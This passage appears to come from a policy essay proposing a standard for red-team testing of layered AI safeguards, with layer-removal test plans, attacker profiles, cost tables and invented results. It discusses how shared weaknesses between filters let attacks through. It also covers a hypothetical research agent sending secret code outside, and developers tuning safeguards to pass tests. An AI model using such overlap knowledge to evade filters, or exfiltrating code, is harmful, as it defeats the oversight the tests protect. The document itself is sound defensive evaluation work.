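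The plant's ordinary control system gets a risk reduction factor below 10, unless its makers built it to the safety standard. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses a failure probability of 1 in 100 for a relief valve and 1 in 10 for the control system, and counts the control system as protection only if it played no part in starting the accident. If the two failed independently, both would fail together once in 1,000 times. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, engineers often mistake a standby copy of the same controller for redundancy. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, recommends different technologies and separate maintenance to keep layers from failing together.

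Nuclear engineers don't expect full independence, so they add a factor for common-cause failure. In the simplest version, a share β of each component's failures has a cause that disables all similar components at once:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If each of two pumps fails 1 per cent of the time and β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, is 10 per cent, both fail about 0.11 per cent of the time, 11 times as often as independent pumps would. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are likely to fail together, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It compiles its database of these joint failures from plants' reports. AI developers have no comparable record, and one would be less useful to them because a pump's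 β stays roughly the same from year to year, while an attacker who finds a weakness that two filters share can exploit it in every attempt and push β towards 100 per cent.

The closest precedent is Common Criteria (2022), an international framework for certifying the security of IT products. When a manufacturer builds a product from certified parts, the parts' certificates give no formal assurance about how they interact, so an evaluator must test the interfaces between them and look for weaknesses in the combination. But certificates for composed products cover attackers only up to one grade above "basic", because the evaluator sees limited design information. Parts certified against highly capable attackers can therefore make up a product with a much weaker certificate. A hospital that puts its own filter around another company's model is in a similar position, since it can't inspect the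 model's training.

| Field | How component results count towards the whole | What causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | They don't replace a measurement of the full system | Attackers |
| Process safety | Engineers may combine them after checking independence | Mostly faults and human error |
| Nuclear power | Analysts combine them with a factor for shared causes | Mostly faults |
| IT security | They support the evaluation, but the combination needs its own tests | Attackers |

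A standard for AI safeguards should require a test of the assembled system, as the two fields that assume an attacker do. The two fields that let engineers calculate the safety of the whole from its parts mainly deal with faults, which don't search for the weakest combination. The standard can still borrow from process safety the practice of limiting the credit for any layer that nobody has properly checked.

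### The specification, item by item

| Item | What the standard would fix |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Versions of the model and each safeguard, thresholds, order, reasoning setting, access tier, data retention, dates |
| Attacker | Skill, knowledge of the safeguards, hours, money, number of accounts, whether bans apply |
| Test arms | Undefended model, each layer alone, the stack with each layer removed, the complete stack |
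| Harmless requests | Everyday and borderline ones, sent through every arm at the same thresholds |
| Grader | Misses and false alarms on a human-labelled sample from every arm |
| Uncertainty | Requests, attempts and separate campaigns, with an upper bound wherever nothing got through |
| Safeguards that act over time | Share of misusing test accounts caught within 1, 7 and 30 days, and time to repair a jailbreak |
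| Claims | Which results may support which statements |
| Retesting | Changes that trigger a new test, and an expiry date |
| Disclosure | What the public, customers, assessors and other developers receive |

A standard would first have to specify the configuration being tested, because every later result depends on it. If it required only a model's name, a developer could test the strictest version and sell a looser one. A developer that offers one version to the public and another to approved laboratories would need a result for each.

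A standard could define a few attacker profiles and require every developer to test each one with the same budget. One profile might be a person with public jailbreaks, one account and a weekend. Another might be a team of four specialists with two weeks, 50 accounts and a full description of the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave their attackers knowledge of the safeguards. Following ISO's example, the developer would report the most successful attack within each profile, along with the average.

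The undefended control is a version of the model without refusal training or filters. Testers need this comparison to tell whether an attack failed because the stack stopped it or because the model lacked the knowledge. Developers can supply such versions, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The results also show how much two runs of the same attack differ without safeguards.

No existing proposal fully specifies which claims each kind of test result can support, and a rule that did so would connect the two levels. A developer should state how often attacks succeed against the complete stack only if the complete stack has been attacked. Component results would help developers find faults and choose further tests. If a developer couldn't test the complete stack, it could claim no more than the result of its best single layer against the same attacker. That limit holds for filters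 that pass requests on unchanged, because an input that gets past all of them must get past the best one. If a layer rewrites requests or changes the model's instructions, the limit may not hold, and the developer should make no claim about the complete stack until someone has tested it.

Disclosure needs several audiences. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. For a safeguard test, the division could look like this:

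| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Results for the complete stack, false refusals, attacker profiles, number of attempts, expiry date, the assessor's statement |
| Business customers | The same for their own configuration, with a list of the safeguards switched off |
| Independent assessor | Results for every arm, thresholds, successful attacks, grader's errors, monitoring logs |
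| Other developers | Attacks that may also work on their models |

The results of tests with layers removed should stay with the assessor because attackers could exploit them. The public would then have to trust the assessor on the most revealing part of the test, so the assessor would need to be free to say publicly when a stack relies on a single layer.

### A test plan for three layers

Suppose a stack has an input filter, trained refusals and an output filter. Each can be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 test arms: the undefended model, three arms with only one layer on, three with only one layer off, and the complete stack.

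In each arm, two automated attackers try 100 harmful requests from three independent starting points, for 600 searches per arm and 4,800 in all. If one attacker may try up to 720 versions of a request and the other 24, as in the seven-safeguard experiment, each arm takes up to 223,200 calls to the system, and all eight take up to nearly 1.8 million. At an assumed one cent per call, the automated part costs up to about $18,000. The tester also sends 1,000 harmless requests through each arm, and people check 100 of the grader's verdicts per arm.

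People can't attack every arm, so two red teams each spend three days on the complete stack and three days on each of the three arms with one layer removed, for a total of 24 team-days. Teams learn as they go, so one starts with the complete stack and the other with the reduced arms. If the team that starts with the reduced arms does much better against the complete stack than the other team, the earlier practice may have helped it.

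These are invented results from the automated attackers, in per cent. The prediction assumes that each layer stops the same share of attacks in combination as it does alone. The undefended control makes it possible to calculate that share. For example, the input filter cuts the success rate from 80 to 20 per cent, so it lets through a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Layers switched on | Predicted from single layers | Measured |
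|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Input filter | – | 20 |
| Refusals | – | 40 |
| Output filter | – | 10 |
| Input filter and refusals | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals and output filter | 5 | 5 |
| Input and output filters | 2.5 | 8 |
| All three | 1.25 | 4 |

Attacks on the complete stack succeed about three times as often as the single-layer results predict. The rows with two layers show that this is because the two filters largely stop the same attacks, whereas refusals combine with either filter as expected. The input filter looks excellent on its own, yet adding it to the other two layers lowers the number of successes in 600 attempts only from 30 (5 per cent) to 24 (4 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike tests of single layers or of the complete stack, the two-layer tests show the developer that a different kind of input filter would probably help more than a better version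 of the present one.

If no attack gets past the complete stack, the last row gives only an upper bound on the success rate. The reduced arms are then even more useful, because attacks may succeed against them often enough for the tester to measure how the layers overlap.

The cost depends on how many combinations the standard requires. This table gives the number of arms and the cost of the automated attacks for each plan. Every plan includes the undefended model and the complete stack.

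| Layers | Each alone, each removed | Also every pair removed | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 ($18,000) | 8 ($18,000) | 8 ($18,000) |
| 5 | 12 ($27,000) | 22 ($49,000) | 32 ($71,000) |
| 7 | 16 ($36,000) | 37 ($83,000) | 128 ($286,000) |
| 10 | 22 ($49,000) | 67 ($150,000) | 1,024 ($2.3 million) |

For three layers, the smallest plan already covers every combination. For ten, testing every combination would take 46 times as much work as the smallest plan, and having both red teams test every arm would take more than 6,000 team-days. A standard could reasonably require the first column from everyone, plus tests that remove pairs of layers wherever there is reason to think the two back each other up.

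### Finding the combinations that matter

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one way to find such reasons before testing starts. Engineers developed it for systems that can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst asks how each control action in the diagram could become unsafe, and finally works out what could cause each unsafe action.

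The third stage uses four questions. Applied to the suspension of an account that someone is using to build a weapon, they might produce the following:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The filter never flags the topic, so reviewers never see the account | Monitoring with that filter switched off |
| Someone takes it wrongly | Reviewers suspend a vaccine researcher | Harmless accounts with unusual traffic |
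| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The user has all the answers before the review | Time from first flag to suspension |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The suspension expires while the investigation continues | Access at the end of a temporary ban |

Only some of these require a component to fail. In the third row, the user can still get the answers when the filter flags correctly and the reviewers judge correctly. Either component would pass a test on its own.

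Mylius tried the method on a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code outside. The analysis found technical faults, such as a memory reset that fails without anyone checking it, and organisational ones. No jailbreak test would reveal, for example, that the security team might detect a theft but delay the shutdown because managers want to finish an urgent project.

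The evidence for STPA in AI is still limited. Mylius compared the results with an earlier safety case that its writers had not meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems. The method also produces scenarios instead of probabilities, so it can't replace any measurement in the test plan. The effort it takes seems manageable, though. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

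The method can also supply triggers for new tests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the rule that safeguards must match the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. If the model becomes too capable for them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Under this rule, a more capable model would need a new assessment even if the developer had not changed any filters.

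### Training against the test

One objection to a common standard is that developers will tune their safeguards to it. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that AI companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Developers could likewise tune a safeguard stack so that it blocks the standard's 100 requests and the known attacks on them but misses everything else.

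Some tuning is harmless or even useful, since a developer that trains against a known jailbreak does stop that jailbreak. It becomes a problem when readers take the improved score as evidence about attacks outside the test. A standard can limit this by fixing the procedure, including the attacker's skill, budget and goals, and letting each red team invent new attacks that developers couldn't have trained against.

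The requests should also come from a private pool. Comparing attack success rates on private and public requests would show how much developers had tuned their safeguards to the public set. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on public requests and 6 per cent on private ones of similar difficulty, the public score is misleading.

But a private set doesn't stay private for long when testers send it through the developer's service, because the developer's logs then contain every request. Testers would have to retire requests after use, get the developer to discard the records, or use secure methods that evaluators have so far tried only on a small scale. If each round uses up 100 requests, a pool of 1,200 lasts 12 rounds. Someone has to write and review the replacements and check that they are about as hard as the old ones.

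A developer could also treat testers' accounts more strictly than customers' accounts. To check for this, the assessor could repeat part of the test from ordinary accounts without telling the staff who run the safeguards. The private pool and the unannounced accounts make cheating harder, but they can't stop a developer from tuning its safeguards to the general kind of request the standard covers. The assessor would therefore need to add new topics from time to time and accept that scores from different years are only roughly comparable.

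### Retesting after changes

The other serious objection is that testing is too slow. Developers adjust their filters constantly and release new models every few months, while a careful test can take weeks. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators already work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. They ask developers to report the time allowed for interpreting the results before release.

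IT security has a partial answer. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules for keeping Common Criteria certificates up to date, provides three routes. For a minor change, the manufacturer writes an impact analysis, and if the authority agrees with it, the old certificate covers the new version. A major change requires a new evaluation, which reuses as much earlier evidence as possible. If the product is unchanged but attackers have new methods, the evaluator repeats mainly the search for weaknesses. The last route matters a great deal for AI because a stack of safeguards can become weaker as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak.

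The three-layer plan shows how much work developers could save by reusing results:

| What changed | What to repeat | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a refusal message | Usually nothing, after a short impact analysis | 0 |
| One filter's threshold | That filter alone and the complete stack, with harmless requests | 2 |
| One filter, retrained | Every arm with that filter on | 4 |
| The underlying model | Everything | 8 |
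| Attackers' methods only | The complete stack with the new attacks, then the reduced arms if it breaks | 1 to 8 |

Retraining the output filter leaves four arms unchanged, so the automated attacks would cost about $9,000 instead of $18,000. Suppose the new filter lets through 5 per cent of attacks on its own instead of 10. If it combined with the other layers as before, the share of attacks getting through the complete stack would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. But if the remaining attacks are the ones that all three layers miss, that share might hardly fall. The developer therefore still has to test the complete stack before claiming the improvement.

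Small changes can also add up. Japan's certification body, IPA, tells manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one originally certified. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could loosen a filter by half a percentage point 20 times and call every step minor. An expiry date would catch changes that the impact analyses missed.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a jailbreak is spreading, a developer should deploy the fix at once and test it afterwards, perhaps within a week.

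Reuse and automation answer much of the objection, because a developer with enough computers can attack all eight arms at once. But the objection still holds for human red teams, who find attacks that programs miss and can't work much faster when a release date moves up. A standard could accept automated tests for routine updates but require human campaigns for each new model and at least twice a year. Between campaigns, the certificate would have to state which version the human testers last attacked.
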